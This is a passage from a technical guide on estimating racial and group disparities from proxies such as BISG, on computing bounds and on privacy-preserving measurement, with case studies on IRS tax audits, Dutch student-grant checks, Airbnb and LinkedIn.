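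The second audit measured racial differences in the chance of having a high income, using race probabilities based partly on occupation, type of employer and capital gains. These variables help predict race but also help determine income, so the exclusion condition was clearly false. For one combination of the racial gaps, the regression gave an estimate of −0.58, compared with −0.08 using recorded race. Adding such variables to a proxy may improve its predictions of race but still make the disparity estimate badly wrong.

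### How many more applicants a proxy requires

Even when its condition holds, regression on probabilities is less precise than a comparison using true labels. The variance of a regression slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of people times the variance of the explanatory variable. With true labels and equal groups, that variable is 0 or 1 and its variance is 0.25. In East and West, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.09. The regression therefore needs about

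$$\frac{0.25}{0.09}\approx2.8$$

times as many applicants for the same precision. With 1,000 applicants and a true gap of 20 points, the margin of error is about 6 points with labels and 10 with the regression. Getting back to 6 would take roughly 2,800 applicants.

A weaker proxy requires a much larger sample. If B made up 60% of one neighborhood and 40% of the other, the variance would be 0.01 and the auditor would need 25 times as many applicants as if group membership were known. A weaker proxy also magnifies the error from small violations of the exclusion condition. If West's approval rate is 3 points higher than East's for reasons unrelated to group, the regression overstates the gap by 3/0.6 = 5 points in the original example, but by 3/0.2 = 15 points with the weaker proxy.

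The sample-size multiplier is one divided by the squared correlation, so it can be roughly estimated for real groups from the CFPB's correlations. For Hispanic applicants, surname alone had a correlation of 0.78 with stated ethnicity, so a surname-only regression needs about 1.6 times as many applicants, which is often practical. For Black applicants, the correlation was 0.40, so it needs about six times as many. Using BISG instead lowers the multiplier for Black applicants to about two, but the auditor then also has to account for the effects of place.

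### Choosing an estimator

If a validation sample is available, the auditor should use it to test both conditions. Regression is suitable if the proxy barely predicts the outcome among people of the same self-reported group. In Kurbucz's turnout audit, surname explained only 0.1% of the remaining variation in turnout once race and precinct were known, while the corresponding figure in the income audit was 13.5%. Weighting is suitable if self-reported group barely predicts the outcome among people with the same proxy values.

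If both conditions fail, the sample can help correct the probabilities. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use people whose race is known to estimate group probabilities that depend on the outcome as well as on name and place, which removes the covariance behind the weighting bias. Suppose a sample from East and West shows that B makes up 74% of approved and 87% of rejected applicants in East, and 15% of approved and 29% of rejected applicants in West. Weighting by these shares gives approval rates of 70% for A and 50% for B, without assuming that neighborhood has no effect. The sample must resemble the rest of the applicants and be large enough to measure the shares well.

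Without a validation sample, the choice depends on what the auditee's system uses to make decisions.

| What affects the outcome | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Only information that is already in the proxy, such as name and address | Weighting |
| Group and individual traits such as income, with no separate effect of name or place within a group | Regression on BISG probabilities |
| Individual traits and place, but not names | BIRDiE, or surname-only regression if the sample is large and surnames are not tied to place within groups |
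| Names as well as individual traits | None of these; collect a validation sample or report bounds |

Most credit audits probably belong in the third row, because local incomes and house prices affect approvals and automated systems seldom consider surnames. The table omits the threshold estimator because it is reliable only when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, and then the other estimators give almost the same answer. The auditor should write down the choice of estimator and the reason for it before calculating any gap, because an auditee that has seen results of 7.2, 12 and 20 points has an incentive to choose the smallest.

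## Giving bounds when the disparity cannot be pinned down

An auditor who cannot defend the assumptions behind any estimator can report bounds, which are the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the records and any assumptions the auditor accepts. For the lender with applicants in East and West, the records alone are consistent with anything from a 28-point gap favoring group B to a 52-point gap favoring group A. Adding two assumptions narrows the range to between 7.2 and 20 points.

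### Bounds without assumptions

In East, 400 of the 500 applicants belong to B and 100 to A, and the lender approved 270 and rejected 230. These are the totals of a two-by-two table whose four inner numbers are missing. If the auditor knew one of them, such as the number of approved A applicants, subtraction would give the other three. But neither the decision records nor the source of the group shares contains any of the four, so the disparity cannot be determined. Kallus and colleagues proved that this is the case whenever some proxy cells contain both groups and both decisions.

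The totals still limit the missing number. If a share $\pi$ of a cell belongs to B and the lender approves a share $y$ of the cell, then

$$\max(0,\ \pi+y-1)\ \le\ P(\text{in }B\text{ and approved}\mid\text{cell})\ \le\ \min(\pi,\ y)$$

The upper limit holds because the approved members of B cannot outnumber either the approved applicants or the members of B. The lower limit holds because, when the approved share and B's share add up to more than 1, the excess must be applicants who are in both groups. In East the limits are 0.34 and 0.54, and dividing them by B's share of 0.8 puts B's approval rate between 42.5% and 67.5%. In West, where only 20% of applicants belong to B, its approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

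Adding up the extreme cases gives the bounds for the whole lender, which approved 600 people:

| | A approved in East | A approved in West | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 0 of 100 | 230 of 400 | 46% | 74% | −28 |
| Largest gap | 100 of 100 | 330 of 400 | 86% | 34% | 52 |

More applicants would not narrow this range. Even with 1,000 applicants, sampling error adds only about 6 points at each end. Kallus and colleagues likewise found in mortgage data that the missing link generally caused more uncertainty than sampling error did.

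A better proxy narrows the range. Adding the surname types from the previous section to the neighborhoods makes four cells, and the same arithmetic gives bounds of −23 and 44 points. The bounds could be tight if the neighborhoods were almost completely segregated. Suppose B made up 98% of applicants in East and 2% in West, and the lender approved 30% of applicants in East and 70% in West. The gap would then have to be between 36 and 44 points, with no assumption about how the lender decides.

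### Error rates, several groups and smoothness

Error rates are harder to bound, because the auditor knows the group shares among all applicants in a cell but not among those who would repay. Suppose a cell has 80 applicants from B and 20 from A, and 60 of the 100 would repay. The lender approves 45 of those 60 and rejects 15. If all 20 A applicants are among the 45, the lender approves every A applicant who would repay but only 25 of the 40 from B, or 62.5%. If the A applicants are instead the 15 rejected applicants who would repay and five who would default, the lender approves none of the A applicants who would repay and all of those from B. Among applicants who would repay, A's approval rate minus B's could therefore be anywhere from −100 to 37.5 points.

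Kallus and colleagues give formulas for this calculation across many cells. They find a group's lowest possible rate by combining the fewest members it could have among the correctly approved with the most it could have among the wrongly rejected, and they find the highest rate by doing the reverse. They proved that the resulting intervals are sharp, meaning that they contain every possible value and no others.

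Three or more groups need a different calculation, because two gaps may not be able to reach their extremes at the same time. If few of a cell's approvals went to Black applicants, more must have gone to White or Asian applicants, which also affects the White-Asian gap. The method therefore finds the largest possible value of a weighted sum of the two gaps, repeats this for many weights, and uses the results to enclose the region of possible pairs. For approval rates, each step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Error rates require solving many linear programs over a grid.

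The auditor can also assume smoothness, meaning that the relationship between group and outcome is similar for people with similar proxy values. For example, if 30% of approved applicants earning $50,000 are Black, the share among those earning $51,000 cannot be 60%. The auditor must choose how fast the share may change with income, and cannot check that choice using two unlinked datasets.

The mortgage study shows how little bounds can reveal when the proxies are weak. It used 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012 by White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants earning up to $100,000. The proxies were county, income, or both. In comparisons of each group with the other two combined, the intervals all contained the disparity calculated from recorded race, but were wide enough to include zero as well. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. With income alone and the strictest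 smoothness assumption that the data did not contradict, the White approval rate was higher than the Black rate or about the same, but the size of that gap and the direction of the White-Asian gap remained unclear. The public file has no surnames, so a lender using BISG should get narrower bounds.

The second case study had much better proxies. It tested a formula that recommends a high or low dose of the blood thinner warfarin, using data on 4,891 patients whose correct dose was known. The disparity was the difference between groups in how often the formula recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Two genes that affect the right dose also vary with ancestry, so they help predict both the outcome and the group. With these genes as proxies, the bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula missed Asian patients more often than others. Adding patients' current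 medications as proxies also showed that the formula did better for Black patients than for White and Asian patients combined. But no set of proxies showed whether it did better for White or Black patients.

### Two assumptions that narrow the range

The lender would have to behave strangely for the disparity to reach either end of the assumption-free range. For it to reach 52 points, the lender would have to approve every A applicant in East and no B applicant in West. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that much milder assumptions can turn the weighting and regression estimates into bounds.

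If the lender approves members of B no more often than members of A within a neighborhood, the true gap is at least the weighting estimate of 7.2 points. If living in the neighborhood with more B residents does not raise the chance of approval within each group, the true gap is at most the regression estimate of 20 points. Both assumptions need to hold only on average.

For the proof, let $Y$ be 1 for an approved applicant, $B$ be 1 for a member of B, and $p$ be the calibrated group probability. The true gap, A's approval rate minus B's, is $\delta=-\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B)/\mathrm{Var}(B)$. The previous section's formula for the weighting error, applied to the gap as a whole, gives

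$$\delta=\hat\delta_W-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B\mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

For regression, split $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p)$ by true group. An overall covariance is always the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the groups' averages, which here gives $E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p\mid B)]-\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The regression estimate is $\hat\delta_R=-\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p)/\mathrm{Var}(p)$, so

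$$\hat\delta_R=\delta-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

The two assumptions state that these average covariances are zero or negative. When both hold, $\hat\delta_W\le\delta\le\hat\delta_R$.

| Assumption | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | 52 |
| Within a neighborhood, B does no better than A | 7.2 | 52 |
| Within a group, applicants in East do no better than those in West | −28 | 20 |
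| Both | 7.2 | 20 |
| Both, applied to probabilities that also use surnames | 9.5 | 18 |

With only 1,000 applicants, the auditor should also allow for sampling error. Extending each end of the 7.2-to-20 range by its own margin of error gives a range of roughly 4 to 30 points.

Both assumptions are plausible for many lenders. Among people with similar names and addresses, B applicants may still have lower savings, and within each group, people in the poorer neighborhood may have lower incomes. But a program that favors B applicants could violate the first assumption, and one that helps everyone in poor neighborhoods could violate the second. If only one covariance has the expected sign, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the true gap lies outside the range between them. This happens in Chen and colleagues' example of the rich and poor neighborhoods, where the estimates are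 18.4 and 115 points and the true gap is 10.

Elzayn and colleagues extend the result to error rates in a separate paper on fairness metrics. Bounding a gap among good borrowers requires both conditions to hold among those borrowers, and the group probabilities must also be calibrated for them. The method uses a small set of people whose groups are known to check the conditions. In tests on voter records and criminal justice data, its bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

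### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The largest application of these bounds uses data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues analyzed about 148 million individual tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary tax audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with BIFSG, using census block groups for location. When a return lacked one or more of the three inputs, as 27% did, they used the remaining inputs.

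Only 0.53% of the returns led to an audit, and about 12% of taxpayers were Black. Those two figures alone are consistent with anything from no audits of Black taxpayers to an audit rate of about 4.3% for them and zero for everyone else. Names and addresses narrow this range, but the researchers found that assumption-free bounds still could not show which group had the higher rate.

The weighting estimate put the IRS audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Sampling error was negligible because there were so many returns, so almost all the remaining uncertainty was about where the gap fell between the two estimates.

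Because a tax audit is unwelcome, the covariances now have to be positive. This means that Black taxpayers must be more likely to be audited than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and that audits must become more common within each group as that probability rises. To test this, Treasury economists matched tax returns to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47% of the records, which gave about 2.5 million people. Both covariances were positive, with p-values below 0.01, and remained so after the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the country. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

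A sample from one state is more reliable for this purpose than for estimating the national gap directly. A direct estimate would require North Carolina voters to have the same disparity as taxpayers elsewhere, while the bounds require only that the two covariances have the same signs. The method failed for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The researchers could not establish the sign needed for the upper bound, and these taxpayers' true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate.

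### Why the tax audits differed by race

The IRS audited Black EITC claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other EITC claimants. In the main breakdown, this difference accounted for 70 to 73% of the overall gap. Another 20 to 21% arose because a higher share of Black taxpayers claim the credit. Other ways of dividing the gap attribute between 32 and 83% of it to the difference in audit rates among claimants.

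The IRS selected most of these returns automatically, without using race, so disparate treatment was an unlikely cause. The amount of underreported tax did not explain the gap either, since Black claimants had higher estimated audit rates than others who had underreported similar amounts.

To find the cause, the researchers used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and examined almost line by line. These examinations showed what an audit would find, including on returns that the ordinary process would never select. The researchers ranked the returns that claimed the EITC by different rules and selected the top 1.45% under each rule, matching the actual audit rate for claimants. The table gives the weighting estimates of the resulting audit rates.

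| Returns selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the audit rule targets reverses the disparity. A rule that targets overclaimed credits mostly finds parents and relatives who wrongly claimed a child, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that tax rules don't let people claim the child of a partner they live with but have not married. A rule that targets all underreported tax mostly finds people who hid business income, and those who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

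The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the link to the real audits is indirect. Public documents describe the main EITC program as a search for ineligible credit claims, and simulating that goal produced audit rates close to the actual ones. The researchers also noted that the agency might prefer this target because of cost, since auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns.

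In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Werfel responded to a senator's questions about the study, stressing that the agency does not consider race when it selects cases. CBS News reported that the IRS might look for "broader tax issues" instead of focusing on the EITC. Werfel later wrote in a letter that internal work by the IRS and the Treasury had confirmed the study's general findings, and that the agency had made initial changes to how it selected EITC cases. The Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel* adds that the agency was shifting its attention toward high earners, partnerships and large corporations.

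According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, the system could also reinforce the disparity because the IRS counted an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer did not reply. The agency's own research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. In a September 2024 letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), an advisory subcommittee wrote that the IRS had updated its selection tools and introduced a new EITC risk score, but that the available data did not show whether these changes would reduce the disparity. Recalculating the bounds on newer returns could show whether they do, although some audits take up to six years to finish.

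### Bounds from an imperfect classifier

Some auditors have only a classifier that assigns each person to a group, along with its error rates. Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the largest error-rate gap that could be hidden behind such labels. The formula is simple when the classifier makes equally many mistakes in each direction. Let $u$ be the share of all people wrongly labeled A, which then equals the share wrongly labeled B, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the shares of all people who have each label and would repay. Then

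$$|\text{true gap}|\le|\text{measured gap}|+u\left(\frac{1}{r_A}+\frac{1}{r_B}\right)$$

Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1% of people in each direction, and good borrowers with each label make up 25% of applicants. The second term is 0.01 × (4 + 4), or 8 points, so if the measured gap is 5 points, the true gap could be as large as 13.

The formula has a condition that the auditor can check without knowing anyone's true group. It requires, among other things, that even if all the classifier's mistakes for a label fell on people with one repayment outcome, no more than half the people with that label and outcome would be mislabeled. The BIFSG labels for North Carolina voters were too inaccurate to meet this condition. About 26% of the people labeled Black did not identify as Black, and at that error rate the condition cannot hold for both borrowers who repay and those who default. The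 method is therefore better suited to traits that a classifier can identify almost perfectly.

Bharti and colleagues tested it on a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, using a second model that guessed the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. The first model's detection rate could have differed between men and women by up to 10 percentage points. Adjusting its predictions to minimize this worst case reduced it to 6 points. A smaller worst case does not guarantee a smaller actual gap. Equalizing detection rates between the guessed sexes instead gave a smaller actual gap but a larger worst case, and an auditor who did not know the patients' actual sex could calculate only the worst case.

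### If the group shares are wrong

All the bounds so far for East and West are calculated from group shares of 80% and 20%, which may be wrong. If B instead makes up 75% of applicants in East and 25% in West, the assumption-free range becomes −38 to 62 points, and the range under both assumptions becomes 6 to 24. An auditor who considers shares of 75, 80 and 85% equally plausible for East, with matching shares for West, should calculate the bounds for each and report the widest range. Under both assumptions, that is the 6 to 24 points calculated from the 75% share.

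Kurbucz derives a general limit on how far miscalibration can push the regression estimate from the truth when the exclusion condition holds. With two groups and no control variables, it is

$$|\text{bias}|\le\frac{c\,|\delta|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

where $c$ is the typical error in the group probabilities. In the example $c$ is 0.05, the true gap under the exclusion condition is 24 points, and the standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.3, so the limit is 4 points. This is exactly the difference between 24 and the original estimate of 20. With a weaker proxy whose standard deviation is 0.1, the same error could move the estimate by 12 points.

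In the tax study, BIFSG appeared to underestimate the probability of being Black among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities on the North Carolina sample, and the results barely changed.

### Acting on an interval

One objection to bounds is that nobody can act on a range of −28 to 52 points. A compliance officer cannot tell from it whether to change the lending rules, and a company that would rather not know about a disparity can keep citing the width of the range as a reason to do nothing. Defenders of bounds reply that a single figure is no more informative. The estimates of 7.2, 12 and 20 points all lie within the range, and choosing any one of them requires an assumption that the reader may never see.

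The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify reporting only the widest range, because some assumptions are much more believable than others, and a validation sample can test some of them. An auditor can report the assumption-free bounds first, then show how far each added assumption narrows them, as in the table above. Readers who reject an assumption can then use the row without it.

The first assumption needs particular care in a dispute because it rules out something the lender may claim, that B applicants do better than their A neighbors. The auditor can respond by calculating how much better they would have to do for the overall gap to disappear. By the previous section's formula, $7.2+0.64d$, the gap within neighborhoods, $d$, would have to be −11.25 points, meaning that the lender's approval rate was 11.25 points higher for B applicants than for A applicants from the same neighborhood.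 A lender claiming this should be able to identify the policy that caused it.

An interval is enough to answer a question when every value in it leads to the same answer. In the tax study, even the lower bound meant that Black taxpayers were audited at nearly three times the rate of others, so the IRS could look for the cause without knowing whether the true ratio was 3 or 4. Bounds can also show which of two models has the smaller disparity, if the largest possible disparity of one is below the smallest possible disparity of the other.

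For the lender in East and West, the range of 7.2 to 20 points shows which group does worse, if both assumptions hold. It does not show whether the lender passes the four-fifths test, because the adverse impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.71. The ratio falls below 0.8 when the gap within neighborhoods exceeds about 9.6 points, so a validation sample would only have to show whether the gap is above or below that figure.

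## Using true group data that the auditee never sees

Collecting a validation sample means asking applicants which group they belong to, and many would rather not tell the company that decides on their loan. An auditor can keep the answers from the auditee, but applicants then have to trust whoever receives the answers instead. They need the most trust for an ordinary survey and the least when their own phone adds random noise to the answer before sending it.

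### A voluntary survey

When the auditee runs the survey itself, it learns every respondent's group and promises not to misuse that information. Hackers could still steal the answers, and later managers could find other uses for them. Hiring a survey firm helps only if the firm keeps the individual answers to itself.

More often, the survey fails because few people reply. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity, but only about 6% have done so, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The company tried to correct for self-selection with a model of who responds, but gave up on the approach. The corrected disparities were in the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and the model had to be recalibrated for every AI system tested.

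### A trusted third party

People can give their group to an outside organization, which combines it with the auditee's decisions and reports only the disparity. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, discuss a 2017 proposal of this kind by Veale and Binns. They point out that people still have to disclose their group to an organization that might be hacked, and that the auditee has to show that organization its model, which the auditee may regard as a trade secret. An auditor who needs only past decisions can avoid seeing the model.

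Airbnb, the home-rental company, has used outside help since 2020 in Project Lighthouse, which compares how often guests succeed in booking a stay. The project uses perceived race instead of self-reported race because hosts may turn guests away. According to Osoba and colleagues, a third party estimates the guests' race, but Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that the company determined it from first names and profile photos. Which account is right matters for judging the system, because in the second case the auditee does see the labels.

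The project also applies two disclosure rules. The first, k-anonymity, requires every record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The second, p-sensitivity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least p different values of the sensitive trait. Without the second rule, five matching records all labeled "Black" would still reveal each person's perceived race.

In a sample of 750,000 Airbnb reservation requests from 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time and guests perceived as White 94.1%. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives 94.8% and 96.2% for 2023, so the gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement looks smaller as a ratio of failure rates. Guests perceived as Black failed to book 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as White in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023.

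Airbnb partly attributes the narrower gap to its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval and making pending requests more prominent to hosts. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from those of everything else that changed in two years. Fewer unanswered requests could also narrow the gap without any host becoming less biased.

### Linkage inside a statistics office

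A national statistics office often has records of where people and their parents were born. The auditee sends the office its case records, the office links them to its own data, and the auditor receives only tables of counts. Everyone in the file is included, so there is no self-selection. However, nobody asks these people for consent, and the office learns whom the auditee suspected or rejected.

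The best-documented example concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students living away from their parents received a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple scoring rule to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents. Staff then picked students by hand for checks and home visits.

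Earlier investigations lacked individual data on origin. The accounting firm PwC compared postcode-level migration statistics and could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. Statistics Netherlands then supplied counts by origin, which the foundation Algorithm Audit analyzed. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

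| Outcome in 2014 | Rate for students of non-European background, relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Scored as high risk | 2.0 times |
| Picked for a check | 6.2 times |
| Picked for a check, among those scored high risk | 5.5 times |
| Picked for a check, among those scored low risk | 1.8 times |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

DUO picked 2,810 of 248,650 grant recipients. Students of non-European background made up 22.0% of recipients but 63.2% of those picked. DUO therefore picked about 3.2% of students in this group, compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. Most of this disparity arose after the algorithm had run, so an audit of the scoring rule alone would have missed most of it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions could have produced the same disparity, for example by exempting student housing from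 visits.

In 2019, students of non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as others to score as high risk. This improvement is doubtful because the rule gave no usable score to students whose parents' address was unknown, and these were disproportionately migrants from outside Europe. Dutch-born children of such migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and staff still picked students of non-European background 3.6 times as often as others.

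Tables of counts limit what an auditor can learn. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the office rounded all counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The rounding hardly affects national figures but matters for small groups. If a table shows 20 of 100 students selected, the true figures could be anywhere from 15 of 104 (14%) to 24 of 95 (25%).

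The auditors also had to choose their tables in advance. They requested figures for 1,401 groups, but none of these broke down the checks by age, education and distance together, so they could not compare the selection rates of students who were alike on all three. The office also classifies the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, which further limits the audit.

The government apologized in March 2024, before the linked data arrived. The education minister later wrote that the data suggested an even more pronounced bias than expected, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government announced a €61 million compensation plan, and in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR.

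In June 2026, the Dutch standards body NEN published a voluntary guideline for testing government profiling algorithms, including simple rules like DUO's that fall outside the EU's AI Act. According to *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) by TNO, a research institute that helped write the guideline, one minimum requirement is to compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, and to justify or fix any large deviation. DUO would need to justify a group making up 63.2% of the people selected but 22.0% of the population. Many agencies will need outside group data to make this comparison. Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) reports that the interior ministry wants to run pilots.

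### Encrypted joint computation

Secure multiparty computation lets two or more organizations calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. The simplest form splits each answer into random pieces. Suppose three applicants want their lender and a regulator to learn how many of them belong to group B, but not which ones. Each applicant writes down 1 for yes or 0 for no and picks a random number from 0 to 99. The applicant sends the random number to the regulator and sends the lender the answer minus that number, plus 100 if the result is negative.

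| Applicant | In group B? | Sent to regulator | Sent to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Last two digits of the sum | | 24 | 78 |

The regulator and the lender exchange only their sums. Adding 24 and 78 gives 102, and the last two digits, 02, are the number of applicants who belong to B. The lender learns nothing about the first applicant from its 64, because every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely whichever answer that person gave. Kilbertus and colleagues use the same method with numbers up to about 18 quintillion.

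The 1,000 applicants in East and West could do this too. Suppose the total is 500 members of B among all applicants, and repeating the calculation for the 600 approved applicants gives 250 members of B. The approval rates are then 250/500, or 50%, for B and 350/500, or 70%, for A. The auditor gets the 20-point gap without assuming anything about neighborhoods. In this simple version, the regulator learns whom the lender approved. Hiding that as well requires multiplying secret numbers, which is possible but slower.

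Splitting the answers protects people only if the two organizations do not pool their pieces. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the regulator has no reason to collude with the company and that both follow the procedure. The totals can also reveal individual answers. If all three applicants had belonged to B, the total of 3 would have revealed everyone's group. Repeating a count with one person left out also reveals that person's answer. An audit therefore needs a minimum group size and a limit on repeated counts.

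Meta planned a system of this kind for Instagram. Its *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* introduced a voluntary one-question survey on race for US users. According to a press release from Meta's technical partner, Oasis Labs, carried by CryptoPotato, an outside survey provider collects the answers and splits them among several outside organizations. Meta sends these organizations encrypted predictions from its models, and they return only combined fairness measures. Neither Meta nor any one of these organizations can read a person's answer, though users still have to trust the survey provider. Both announcements came at the start of the project, so they contain no findings about Instagram.

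Meta's system for reducing racial differences in who sees certain ads uses BISG rather than true group data, according to Osoba and colleagues. But surveys that rely on secret sharing can work at a useful scale. Buxbaum, Tassis and colleagues collected secret-shared browsing data from nearly 8,000 people around the 2024 US election to estimate support for the candidates (*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion*).

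### Noise added to each answer

People can also protect themselves by answering falsely at random, a technique called randomized response. Suppose a survey asks whether someone belongs to group A or group B. The respondent tosses two coins in private and gives the false answer if both land heads. About a quarter of the answers are then wrong, and nobody else knows which ones.

If the groups are equally large, three quarters of the people who report A really belong to it. With true approval rates of 70% and 50%, their approval rate is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65%. The rate among people who report B is 55%, so the 20-point gap appears as 10. In general, if a share $f$ of answers is flipped and the groups are equal,

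$$\text{observed gap}=(1-2f)\times\text{true gap}$$

The auditor divides by 0.5 to get back to 20 points, but this also doubles the margin of error. Returning the margin to its original size takes about four times as many respondents.

This problem is much worse for small groups. If B is only 10% of the population, members of A who flipped their answer outnumber members of B who answered truthfully by three to one. The 20-point gap then appears as 4.3 points, and the auditor needs about nine times as many respondents.

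Differential privacy quantifies the protection by limiting how much one person's true answer can change the probability of any result that an observer might see. In the version for individual answers, that probability may change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With the two coins, someone in B reports B 75% of the time and someone in A reports B 25% of the time, so the factor is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1.

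The guarantee weakens if the auditor asks the same person repeatedly, because the true answer soon becomes the most frequent one. Software should therefore draw the noise once and reuse the resulting answer. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how Apple used differentially private statistics to check for bias in a feature that stores state-issued IDs on phones.

### LinkedIn's combined system

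LinkedIn uses both encryption and noise, but between two of its own teams. The responsible-AI team holds the race data and the product team holds the outcomes. Most of the race data are BISG probabilities, and the rest are survey answers from the 6% of members who gave them. The responsible-AI team randomly changes 5.3% of these answers and slightly lowers the highest probabilities so that nobody can tell real answers from estimates.

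The teams then match their files without showing each other the member numbers. Each team encrypts its own numbers with its own key, then uses that key to encrypt the numbers the other team has already encrypted. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so the same member gets the same code in both files. The teams delete the codes after matching.

The product team encrypts its outcomes with a method that lets others add the encrypted values and multiply them by known numbers. Suppose two members have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being Black, and the system gave a good result only to the first. The responsible-AI team weights each member by that probability, which gives encrypted totals of 0.7 good results and 0.9 people. It multiplies both totals by the same random number, say 13, before returning them. The product team decrypts them to get 9.1 and 11.7, from which it can work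 out the group's rate, 78%, but not the original totals.

Osoba and colleagues report two production tests. The first covered the top six places in a system that ranks members. If the system unfairly favored one group, people ranked just below that group's members should often turn out to be more relevant. The test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, treated as one group, with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair favoring. The second test compared the quality of recommendations that members of six groups received and found no significant difference. But all six groups scored below 80% of the system's overall figure, probably because the test excluded users outside the US and users in states with certain privacy laws.

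These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may appear. The system uses the weighting estimator, which usually understates a gap, and its confidence intervals don't account for errors in BISG. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two groups' scores each have a standard error of 1 point, a gap of 2.8 points is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points.

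The noise also gives limited protection. LinkedIn's $\varepsilon$ is 4.5, which allows a factor of 90. In a population that is 6% Black, a survey record marked "Black" would be correct about 85% of the time, compared with 16% under the two-coin method. Osoba and colleagues place an $\varepsilon$ of 4.5 at the high end of what researchers consider a strong guarantee on its own. They rely mainly on encryption, deletion and internal rules to protect the data during a test. LinkedIn already holds the true survey answers, so the noise mainly protects respondents against anyone who compares repeated tests.

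Building such a system is expensive. Testing and debugging it costs at least ten times as much as it would for a comparable program run by one party.

### Correcting a proxy estimate with a small sample

An auditor can combine a proxy estimate for all applicants with true group labels for only a few of them, a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The auditor uses the labeled sample to measure the error in the proxy estimate, then subtracts it.

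For the weighting estimator, the missing piece is the covariance between group and outcome among people with the same group probability. A random sample with self-reported groups provides an estimate of it:

$$\hat\delta=\hat\delta_W-\frac{\text{sample mean of }(B_i-p_i)(Y_i-\bar Y)}{P(B)\,(1-P(B))}$$

Here $B_i$ is 1 for members of B, $p_i$ is the group probability, $Y_i$ is 1 for approved applicants and $\bar Y$ is the overall approval rate. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants, split between East and West as before, and 2,000 chosen at random all state their group. Weighting gives a gap of 7.2 points. If the sample mean is −0.032, the correction is 0.032/0.25, or 12.8 points, and the corrected gap is 20 points.

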